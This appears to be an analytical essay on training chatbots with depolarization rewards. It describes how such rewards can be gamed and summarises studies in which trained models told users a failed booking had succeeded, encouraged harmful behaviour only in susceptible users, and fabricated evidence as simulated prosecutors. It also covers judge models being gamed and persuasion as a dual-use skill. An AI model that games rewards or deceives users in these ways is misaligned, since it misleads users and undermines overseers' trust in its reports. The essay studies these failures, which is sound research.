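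The assistant is in the same position as the cobra breeders, because the developer ties its reward to the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says the models it studied were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, but that later ones might be able to. Even so, a model can do damage without planning to, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

### Three bots with the same score

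A user who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. A warming bot improves the user's opinion of the other party, a cooling bot worsens their opinion of their own party, and a souring bot worsens their opinion of both.

| | Own party | Other party | Gap | Reward for a smaller gap | Change in warmth toward the other party |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the conversation | 75 | 25 | 50 | | |
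| After the warming bot | 75 | 35 | 40 | 10 | +10 |
| After the cooling bot | 65 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| After the souring bot | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10 | −5 |

All three bots earn 10, although the souring bot has left the user more hostile to the other party than before.

The reward is even less suitable in extreme cases. The assistant receives 50 when a user ends up rating both parties 0, the same as when a user ends up rating both 75. It receives 100 when a user changes sides and ends up rating their old party 25 and the other 75. The developer can stop rewarding conversion by using the absolute size of the gap, but the assistant would still receive 50 when a user ends up with contempt for both parties.

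Looking at the two thermometers separately helps, because cooler feelings toward one's own party can't inflate a measure of warmth toward the other party. Lira Luttges and colleagues use that warmth as their main measure. On it, the warming bot scores 10, the cooling bot 0 and the souring bot −5. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a conversation with a disagreeing co-partisan narrowed the gap mainly by cooling people toward their own party. A conversation like that would also score lower by this measure than by the gap.

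An assistant could still raise this measure easily by flattering the other party, or by remarking that fair-minded people seldom rate anyone below 50. A developer could detect the second tactic by asking users to rate a group that never came up, such as dentists. Users who have merely learned to give higher numbers should rate dentists higher too. But if the developer then subtracted the change in the dentists' rating from the reward, training would favor remarks that encourage generosity only toward political parties.

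The developer could also subtract points for any drop in the own-party rating, which would give the cooling bot a score of −10 and the souring bot −20. But this would penalize deserved drops too. If the user asks about a bribery scandal in their own party, an honest answer will probably lower that rating, so the penalty would favor an assistant that played the scandal down.

### Other routes to a good score

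An assistant rewarded when users express moderate policy opinions could teach them to pick the middle answer. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a simulated recommender rewarded for depolarization.

The assistant pulled the simulated users' beliefs into a narrow band around the center, with peaks slightly to the left and right. It probably stopped there because moving them closer to the center brought little extra reward. To find out whether real users had changed their minds or just their answers, a developer could move the moderate option away from the middle of the scale. If "keep the current level" of immigration is at 2 on the new scale, users who now favor the current level should answer 2, while users who have learned to pick the middle will still answer 4. Training an assistant to pass that test would favor one that taught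 users the phrase "keep the current level" and a stock sentence defending it.

**Making people indifferent.** *PACIFIER* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that chooses whom to moderate in a simulated social network and receives more reward the less polarization remains. One version sets the chosen person's opinion to zero, and another removes the person from the network. This is harmless in a simulation, but the real counterpart is a citizen who stops following politics. Questions about political interest and plans to vote would reveal this, and official turnout records would be better still. An assistant could still raise stated plans to vote by ending each conversation with a reminder, and raise actual turnout with another reminder on election day, even among people who no longer cared about the result.

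**Withholding facts that anger.** The evasive assistant in the Senate vote example increased users' warmth by leaving out facts that would have angered them. To catch this, a developer could quiz users briefly on the public record, including facts that embarrass each party, and have reviewers check the transcripts for omissions. If the quiz counted toward the reward, the assistant could teach the facts that tend to appear on it and leave out the rest. It could also mention an awkward vote halfway through a long reply, so that users remembered the vote without learning why it mattered.

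**Pleasing the surveyor.** Users may report warmth because they can tell that someone wants them to. Kim and colleagues presented their follow-up as an unrelated study, which makes it harder to guess the answer they hoped for. Lira Luttges and colleagues discouraged insincere answers by requiring participants who chose a conversation with a real opponent to go through with it. But a user who has learned that decent people give high ratings will also give them in an unrelated survey. An assistant could also get more people to choose the conversation by promising that it will be short and pleasant, without improving their opinion of anyone.

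Rewarding measured depolarization can also credit the assistant for changes it did not cause. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, hostility fell by 0.27 standard deviations after discussions in which people defended their own view to an AI, and by 0.34 after debates. Yet overall, the AI conversations had no detectable advantage over the conditions without an AI. Comparing results with a control group reveals this problem, unless the developer chooses a control group that makes the assistant look more effective than it is.

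**Producing shifts that vanish.** *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes a proposal to put feeling thermometers on social media and use the answers to judge the posts a user has just seen. It also warns that promoting puppy videos could produce more posts that both sides like without affecting political discussion. An assistant could do something similar by cheering users up just before the second survey.

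A survey a month later would catch most of that. It could also be gamed by prompting users to have another friendly conversation the day before, or by annoying the least receptive users enough that they never answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 82 percent of participants came back, with no sign that their assigned conversation affected who did. A developer with unpaid users could not count on such a high return rate, or on the conversations having no effect on who responds.

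A developer with a depolarization target could also report only the statistic that gives the better result. In the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, so many ratings were near the bottom of the scale a week after the final conversation that the planned comparison of averages was unreliable. That comparison showed no significant effect, but a comparison of ranks showed one about 21 percent as large as the immediate effect. The paper reports both analyses.

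Ovadya and Thorburn expect a broad set of measures to work better than any single one. Each additional measure makes cheating harder, but it would make sense to keep a few measures out of training as independent checks.

### Earlier experiments with simulated audiences

No one knows how often training on real users would lead models to these routes, but researchers have trained models to win approval, votes and belief from simulated people.

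In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

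The model also learned to treat users differently. In therapy-like conversations, only some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. Even when these were 2 percent of all users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A depolarizing assistant might likewise learn to mislead only the users on whom deception works, and a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably miss it.

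Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead.

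El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, on the messages that simulated customers, voters and social media users preferred. In the election task, one version of Llama beat the untrained model about 55 percent of the time, while the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. In the social media task, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for a Qwen model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama.

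Approval may also be a poor reward because it may favor pandering. The theoretical model in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) suggests that pandering is worst for people torn between what they think is true and what they would like to be true. An AI that panders to them may send extreme messages and increase polarization.

### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

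*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an attitude-change reward. The researchers built a persuasion game from 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and another the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction, and after each turn the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty.

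The prosecutors were small Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. The researchers trained on 1,121 of the cases and tested on the other 100. The reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third turn, and r_f is a small bonus for putting the answer in the right format. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the argument was honest or the defendant guilty. A neutral juror started at 50 percent, and a stubborn one started at 10 percent and had instructions to update reluctantly.

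Training worked very well by the measure it used. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. But the models also went from inventing about one claim per game against this juror before training to inventing more than six after 100 training steps. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and no pub had surveillance video in the period the records cover.

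The researchers sorted the prosecutors' methods into 42 strategies and called 11 of them misaligned, including fabricating evidence, misrepresenting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Training increased the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25 percent. The smaller model used false information in 73 percent of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

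Both models also made up substantially more claims than before in two settings they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The larger model's count of made-up claims more than doubled.

Honest persuasion could score well too. Across 8,800 games, after accounting for differences between cases, models and prompts, the strategies most strongly associated with a large shift in belief included misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe. They also included some strategies the researchers called aligned, such as logical argument, so the reward did not favor the honest ones. A developer of a civic assistant would want a stricter list of aligned strategies, since the researchers' list includes time pressure and playing to confirmation bias.

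Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because training had apparently damaged the models' ability to tell evidence from invention. When the researchers asked models from different stages of training whether the same invented claims were true, the later models were worse at recognizing the fabrications, and all the models did worse when asked in the middle of the role-play.

### Which safeguards worked

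Wei and colleagues tried written rules listing permitted and forbidden strategies, a few hundred example games without misaligned strategies, and a penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that a judge model found. The table shows the change in the number of misaligned strategies per game against the stubborn juror.

| Safeguards | When measured | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
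| Rules | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Rules and penalty | After 200 training steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Rules, examples from GPT-5.4-mini and penalty | After 200 training steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

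Without the penalty, the benefits of rules and examples faded once the models were trained on belief shift. Some models used strategies that their own reasoning had just listed as forbidden.

Combining rules, examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty worked best. It also preserved more persuasive power, with belief shift rising by 31.0 percent for the smaller model and 48.5 percent for the larger one, compared with 27.3 and 26.0 percent with only the rules and the penalty. All of these gains were well below the gains without a penalty, so making the models more honest also made them less persuasive. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, which is unfortunate for civic uses, where a polite falsehood is probably the greater danger.

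The researchers also trained models to recognize fabricated claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. So a developer can't assume that an assistant will stop making false claims just because it can recognize them.

The same judge model set the penalty and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so the models may partly have learned which strategies it misses. Human reviewers checked 30 games, including some by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small.

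### From simulated jurors to citizens

The simulated juror was unusually easy to fool because its instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true". Inventing evidence was therefore a nearly perfect strategy. Citizens have no such instruction, and when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information for real people, the model did not become more persuasive. Their reward model reduced accuracy somewhat, but it caused nothing like a sixfold rise in fabrication. A reward based on real people's answers would probably encourage invention much less than this juror did.

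That offers little reassurance if developers train on simulated users to save money. The assistant would learn whatever works on the simulated users, and citizens would hear the fabrications whether or not they believed them. Skills learned this way can also carry over to people. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the one from the model trained on simulated customers in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. That test covered only sales and did not measure whether anyone had been deceived.

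The choice of target matters too. A reward for warmth resembles the prosecutor's reward because a larger increase always gets a higher reward. Under a calibration reward, moving the juror from 10 to 96 percent would score −0.74 instead of 0.86 if the evidence supported only a 10 percent chance of guilt. If the defendant really was guilty, though, a calibration reward would still need a separate penalty for false claims.

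Such a penalty would be harder to apply outside the courtroom game. Wei and colleagues could count fabrications because each case had a complete list of evidence, but there is no such list for a conversation about immigration. A developer could give the assistant a fixed file of sources in each training conversation and penalize claims that go beyond it. This would not penalize leaving out a true fact, which may be the easiest way to make a user feel warmer toward the other party. The game allowed prosecutors to choose which evidence to reveal, and none of the 11 misaligned strategies covers omission.

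## Unequal movement of political groups under an average score

The rewards described so far are averages over all users, so they don't depend on whose opinions moved. An assistant could therefore earn the full reward for moderation while shifting public opinion toward one party, even if it never invented a fact.

### The same score with a partisan shift

Subtracting 4 from each answer on the seven-point immigration scale puts the midpoint at 0 and the ends at −3 and +3. Suppose half of an assistant's users are at +3, completely opposed to reducing immigration, and the other half are at −3, completely in favor. One version of the assistant moves everyone one point toward the middle. Another version moves only the users at +3, by two points toward the middle.

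| | First group | Second group | Average distance from the middle | Average opinion | Gap between the groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | +3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Both groups move by one | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the first moves, by two | +1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

Both versions earn the same reward, but the second also shifts average opinion a full point toward lower immigration. The shift doesn't show up in the gap between the groups, which Walter also measured. A developer would notice it only by tracking average opinion or each group separately.

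If two political groups differ in size, average opinion can shift even when both move equally far toward the middle. For example, if 60 percent of users start at +3 and 40 percent at -3, the average is 0.6, and it drops to 0.4 when everyone moves one point toward the middle. To keep the average at 0.6, the smaller group would have to move 1.5 points for every point the larger group moved.

### Why training might favor one side

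In the example the two versions tie, so a small imbalance in the data is enough to decide between them. Let p be the first group's share of the scored conversations, and m₁ and m₂ the distances the two groups move toward the middle. The average reward is

$$R = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_2$$

If the first group accounts for 60 percent of the conversations, the lopsided version scores 1.2 and the even one still scores 1. Unequal survey completion has the same effect. If the groups are the same size but half of the first completes the final survey and only a quarter of the second does, the first group accounts for two thirds of the responses and the lopsided version scores 1.33.

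One group may also be easier to move, for instance because it trusts the assistant more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had first read a warning that its training data leaned toward the other party. If one party's supporters already suspect such bias, an assistant gets more reward for the same effort by persuading the other party's supporters.

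An assistant that can tell which side a user is on can learn a different approach for each side, so it doesn't have to neglect either. It would still tend to change attitudes more in the group that is easier to move. Its reward model would also be more accurate for whichever group had supplied more of the data.

Maximizing an average has produced similar gaps in other fields. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained systems to choose actions from past records. In one test, a system used census data to learn to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Two demographic groups started with almost equal average rewards, 0.498 and 0.501. After training, the averages were 0.902 and 0.737. Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew from 0.003 to 0.165. The gap also widened in the four other comparisons they show alongside this one.

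There is also some evidence that training can tilt a model politically when nobody has asked for it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave policy questions from a large American election survey to three families of models, before and after developers turned them into assistants. Most of the earlier versions gave answers near the political center. The assistants all answered further to the left, close to the average strong Democrat. This tilt in the models' answers may or may not carry over to what users think.

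### What experiments find by party

Walter reports that the moderating chatbot worked equally well on liberals and conservatives, but the regression behind this claim doesn't test whether the chatbot's effect differed between the two groups. It pools people who talked with the moderating chatbot and people who talked with the control chatbot. In this combined sample, liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.035 points in how far they moved (p = 0.599).

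Averages in Walter's appendix allow a rough version of the missing comparison, on the seven-point scale of support for Ukraine.

| | Before | After | Change | Change beyond the control group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liberals, moderating chatbot | 4.70 | 4.53 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| Liberals, control chatbot | 4.77 | 4.83 | +0.06 | |
| Conservatives, moderating chatbot | 2.84 | 2.95 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
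| Conservatives, control chatbot | 2.97 | 2.99 | +0.02 | |

Liberals account for about 70 percent of the narrowing between the camps. If the camps were equal in size, average opinion would have moved 0.07 points toward less aid. Walter also found that people with strongly pro-Ukraine views were more likely than others to moderate, which is consistent with that shift.

All of this could easily be chance. Individual answers varied so much that an experiment with 811 people could reliably detect a difference in effect between liberals and conservatives only if it was at least about 0.38 points, roughly as large as the chatbot's average effect. So Walter's data are compatible with both equal and quite unequal effects.

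*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested slanted chatbots on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. The researchers assigned each participant to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no deliberate slant, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants discussed two obscure topics, one that liberals usually favor (such as multifamily housing) and one that conservatives usually favor (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage).

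Compared with the neutral chatbot, the liberal chatbot reduced support on the conservative topics by similar amounts in both parties. The conservative chatbot raised support among Democrats but not detectably among Republicans, who probably had little room to agree more. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot had almost the same effect on both parties, roughly quadrupling the odds of a more conservative shift. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on those topics because the neutral chatbot had also moved both parties to the left, a shift that a developer using the neutral chatbot as a control would have missed.

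In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot moved about 8.4 percent of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans' services. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot also moved about 8.4 percent, but in the opposite direction. However, the researchers measured these changes against participants' own first budgets rather than a control group, and only immediately afterward.

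Candidates produced a less even picture. Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in December 2025, had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Suppose an assistant gave every voter the case for the other candidate, with these effects and equal numbers on each side. Voters would end up 2.7 points less polarized on average, and average preference would shift 1.2 points toward Harris. (Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the movement among Harris supporters at more than two points, which would bring the shift below one.)

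In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told 404 Media in *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans already knew the candidates well, and that people respond less to new evidence the more they have already heard. If he is right, the party that moves further may change from issue to issue, depending on whose supporters have heard less of the other side's case.

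In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that this happened despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. An AI model checked the claims, but the researchers validated it against professional fact-checkers and confirmed the difference with politically balanced groups of laypeople. Rand's explanation is that the internet text used for training contains more inaccurate claims from the right.

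This is a problem for a developer who rewards moderation and deducts points for false claims. Moving a liberal toward the middle requires arguments from the right, where the model makes more errors and so loses more points. Training would therefore favor moving conservatives. Dropping the deduction would expose users to more false claims, so it would be better to supply checked arguments for both sides, as Walter did.

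Experiments disagree about whether people resist a chatbot that argues against their own side. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for a candidate moved the candidate's opponents more than supporters. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans discuss gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with a chatbot, and found that people moved less when it argued against their own party. They had predicted similar movement and want the result replicated before anyone relies on it. Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. On the 100-point scale used by Lin and colleagues, a candidate's supporters start near the end and can't move much further. Aldahoul and colleagues asked a single question that people could answer only with "support" or "oppose", so a softened opinion didn't count unless the person switched answers.

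Chatbots instructed to argue a side moved people in both directions. Conservative instructions multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, and liberal instructions multiplied the odds of a liberal answer by about 1.5. Different models argued each side, so the difference between the two effects may not come from the arguments or the audience. Without such instructions, the same models had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points), even though the researchers had picked them for their leanings. This suggests that giving an assistant a persuasive goal creates a greater risk of unequal movement than an ordinary assistant's leanings do. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot gives some reason to doubt this, at least on topics that people know little about.

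### Equal movement and equal accuracy

Unequal movement is a defect under the midpoint target, because nothing justifies moving one side further than the other. Under an accuracy target, it can be the result of success. Suppose 40 percent of one party's supporters and 10 percent of the other's believe that three times as many immigrants arrive as really do. An assistant that corrects everyone with this belief lowers the share by 40 percentage points in the first party and 10 in the second.

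Equal movement would be worse for both parties. If the assistant stopped after 10 points in each, 30 percent of the first party would still be wrong. It couldn't lower the share of the second party who are wrong by 40 points, because only 10 percent were wrong to begin with. To change the beliefs of 40 percent of that party, it would also have to talk another 30 percent out of the correct figure and into a different error, such as believing that hardly anyone arrives.

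So for an accuracy target, it is natural to compare how wrong each group remains, and by that standard full correction has the same result for both parties. Its political effects may still be unequal. If learning the true figure makes people less keen to restrict immigration, correcting this one claim will change the first party's policy opinions more.

The choice of claims therefore determines how far each party moves, even when the answer key is entirely correct. Suppose 40 percent of one party and 10 percent of the other believe each false claim. If the first party is wrong more often on three claims and the second on one, correcting every false belief moves the first party by an average of 32.5 percentage points per claim and the second by 17.5. If each party is wrong more often on two claims, both move by 25.

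A developer who picked claims by how often people repeat them online would probably move the right further. Waldron quotes Gordon Pennycook, another senior author of the *Nature* paper, as saying that many studies have found that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information. But people can share a claim without believing it, so the difference may be smaller for beliefs.

### Remedies and what they cost

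Reporting results by group is the mildest remedy. A developer would publish how far each party moved, how wrong each remains and where average opinion ended up. The main difficulty is sample size. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between liberals and conservatives on Walter's measure would take about 2,900 people, more than three times the number who took part. Comparisons by age, religion or region would each need enough people too, and the more comparisons a developer runs, the more will look alarming by chance. The developer must also ask people about their politics, which is easier to justify with consenting survey participants than with ordinary users.

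Reporting leaves the reward alone, so training could keep producing the same imbalance. The constraint that Guo and colleagues use changes the reward itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \le \epsilon$$

V is the average reward, V₁ and V₂ are the averages for the two groups, and ε is the largest gap between them that the developer will accept. Whenever the gap exceeds ε, the algorithm gives more weight to the group with the lower average and less to the group with the higher one. With more than two groups, it adjusts the weights of the pair with the largest gap.

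Training can limit the gap between groups with little effect on the average. Guo and colleagues tested such a constraint on the timing of reminders to pick up prescriptions. In the original records, 73 percent of women and 69 percent of men responded. The estimated rates rose to 80 and 73 percent with unconstrained training, and to 79 and 75 percent with constrained training. In other cases, limiting the gap lowers the average. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that in a simulation of lending decisions, stronger penalties cut the gap between groups from 0.30 to 0.02, but a penalty slightly too weak to meet the limit gave a higher average reward.

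A third approach is to maximize the reward of whichever group is doing worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision. In simplified notation, its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; E[\,r_u(x,y)\,] - \beta D$$

where r_u is the reward for group u and βD is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea without a separate reward model and reports large improvements for the groups that had been doing worst.

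The table shows how each rule scores this section's two examples. The reward is how far people move toward the midpoint or, for the false belief, the percentage of each party's members whom the assistant corrects.

| Rule | Midpoint: both groups move by 1 | Midpoint: one group moves by 2 | False belief: correct everyone (40 and 10) | False belief: correct 10 in each party |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
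| Average | 1 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| Average minus the difference between groups | 1 | −1 | −5 | 10 |
| Group that moved least | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both group rules fix the midpoint example but fail in the false-belief example. Penalizing the difference between the parties gives a higher score for leaving 30 percent of the first party misinformed. The rule for the worst-off group gives the same score whether or not those people are corrected, because it counts the second party as falling behind when that party only had fewer errors to correct.

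A developer with an accuracy target should therefore apply these rules to the errors that remain. Correcting everyone then leaves both parties at zero, which satisfies every rule. But a penalty on the difference still has another flaw, because holding one group back also reduces the difference. Suppose the first party's error rate stays at 40 percent. Correcting the second party's 10 percent would widen the gap from 30 points to 40, so a strong enough penalty would favor leaving them misinformed. Guo and colleagues warn that their method can give a group negative weight, which means deliberately making its results worse, and that this may be undesirable in practice.

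Protecting the worst-off group avoids that, since leaving the second party misinformed does nothing for the first. But one stubborn group can then dominate the training. *APPA* (2026) warns that learning may stall when each step ignores every group but the worst, and instead adjusts the groups' weights gradually so that all of them still count. A more basic objection is that when the target is an opinion, the "worst-off" group is the one that has been hardest to persuade, and its members may have good reasons for not changing their minds. Pressing hardest on the voters who have resisted most makes much less sense than continuing to try to get medicine to patients who haven't collected it.

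Developers can also intervene earlier, in the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into the reward model's training and offers a choice of fairness definitions. One, which resembles equal movement, requires the model's predicted preferences to be the same on average for every group. Another, which resembles equal accuracy, requires the same rates of correct and mistaken predictions for every group. The second suits a civic reward better, because people in different parties may respond differently to the same reply, and predictions that left out this difference would mislead the developer. Neither definition would stop training from exploiting a difference that the reward model had predicted correctly.

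Balancing the claims means choosing them so that the two parties start out equally wrong overall. This remedy fits accuracy best because the assistant can still correct every error it meets, but it leaves some errors out of the set. If a search found 70 false claims believed mostly by one party and 30 believed mostly by the other, a balanced set could use 30 of each and would leave out the other 40. Adding trivial errors from the second party would even up the numbers, but the consequences would still be unequal, since a false belief about election fraud matters more than one about a senator's hometown.

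Balance in training also doesn't ensure balance in use, because users choose the topics. If immigration is in the news for a year and one party's supporters hold most of the false beliefs about it, an accurate assistant will mostly be correcting them that year.

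## Whether training a depolarizing chatbot trains a persuader

Even if an assistant moved both parties equally and never stated a falsehood, a propagandist might want to get hold of it. Training would have made it good at changing minds, which is useful for much besides civic peace. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use", meaning that it can serve harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. The dual-use argument against rewarding depolarization has four premises:

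1. Rewarding a model for depolarization makes it better at changing minds.
2. That skill carries over to other aims.
3. Whoever controls the model's prompt, parameters or reward can redirect the skill.
4. The added risk outweighs the civic gain.

Anyone who accepts all four should oppose the target, even if they think depolarization is a good thing.

### Does the reward teach persuasion?

Rewarding a model for changing users' attitudes would probably teach it some persuasion. But the model can also raise its score in other ways, such as teaching users to pick the middle answer. It also may not learn much from measured attitude changes, because they are noisy.

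The reward model built by Hackenburg and colleagues made open models more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a less clear result. They trained a small Llama model on text from conspiracy websites, then on written arguments for various claims, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, which taught it to prefer the one that had changed readers' opinions more. In the experiment, 835 people in the United States read short texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico.

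| Source of the texts | Average attitude change |
|---|---:|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after further training on arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama after further training on pairs of arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Training on pairs most resembles a civic reward, because it used measured changes of opinion, but it added only 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. The data for both stages came from the same collection, so the model may already have learned from the arguments most of what it could learn from the pairs.

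Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis before collecting the data. They used static texts, measured opinions only immediately afterwards, and did not test a model trained on arguments alone. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which is strange because general models have changed opinions in many other experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their reward model increased persuasion, while fine-tuning made no detectable difference. So training can make a model more persuasive, but it is unclear how reliably a reward for attitude change would do so. An accuracy reward might mostly teach a model to explain things well, since models told only to inform people have corrected conspiracy beliefs about as well as models told to persuade.

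### One model, opposite instructions

Dalmiere and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness is "orthogonal" to a model's ideological biases, and that a developer could therefore train one without the other. However, they did not train a model for one aim and test it on the opposite aim.

Costello and colleagues did test opposite aims, though with prompts rather than training. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each participant talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In all but one study, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. The first three studies, which formed the January 2026 version of the paper, had 2,724 participants, and a fourth has since raised the total to 3,996.

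| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

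Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory when promoting it about as much as it lowered belief when debunking it. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations. Participants in the first two studies thought the promoting chatbot had better arguments and gave them more new information than the debunking one. However, a pooled analysis of all four studies reports higher ratings for debunking, so it is uncertain whether people prefer the promoting chatbot.

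Debunking had some advantages. In the first study, it moved 16 percent of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7 percent that far. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would publicly post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points, while no model told to promote a theory raised that share by more than 9 points. A propagandist might therefore persuade people in private without getting many of them to spread the message.

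In the first study, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief down to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, and no one would arrange such a conversation for a propagandist's audience.

This evidence shows that one model can argue well in both directions. The dual-use argument also requires that practice in one direction improve performance in the other, which no one appears to have tested for civic attitudes. The nearest evidence is from Wei and colleagues, who trained prosecutor models to change a juror's belief and found that the models also made up more claims when selling a house. But fabrication is a habit, and a persuasive skill may not carry over as easily.

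How much persuasive skill carries over to other uses probably depends on the training target. An assistant trained to move everyone's views on immigration to the midpoint has learned to argue for less immigration with some users and for more with others. Someone who wanted to move the whole country in one direction would need only one of those two skills. An assistant trained to make people warmer toward the other party has practiced finding out what a user dislikes about that party. That would also help someone who wanted to inflame the dislike, though they would need different arguments.

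### Limiting a model to accurate claims

An assistant trained to persuade people only with accurate claims may be less useful to a propagandist, because there is usually less good evidence for a false claim than against it. The third study by Costello and colleagues offers some support for this. They told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was debunking a claim or promoting it. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion lost roughly two thirds of its effect.

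Part of the drop occurred because the model refused to argue for the theory in 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to promote it. It often began presenting accurate information instead and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had only 64 percent of the standard version's effect.

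Mostly true statements still have a considerable effect. The model could stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, which researchers call paltering. A penalty for false claims would not stop a hostile operator from using the assistant this way.

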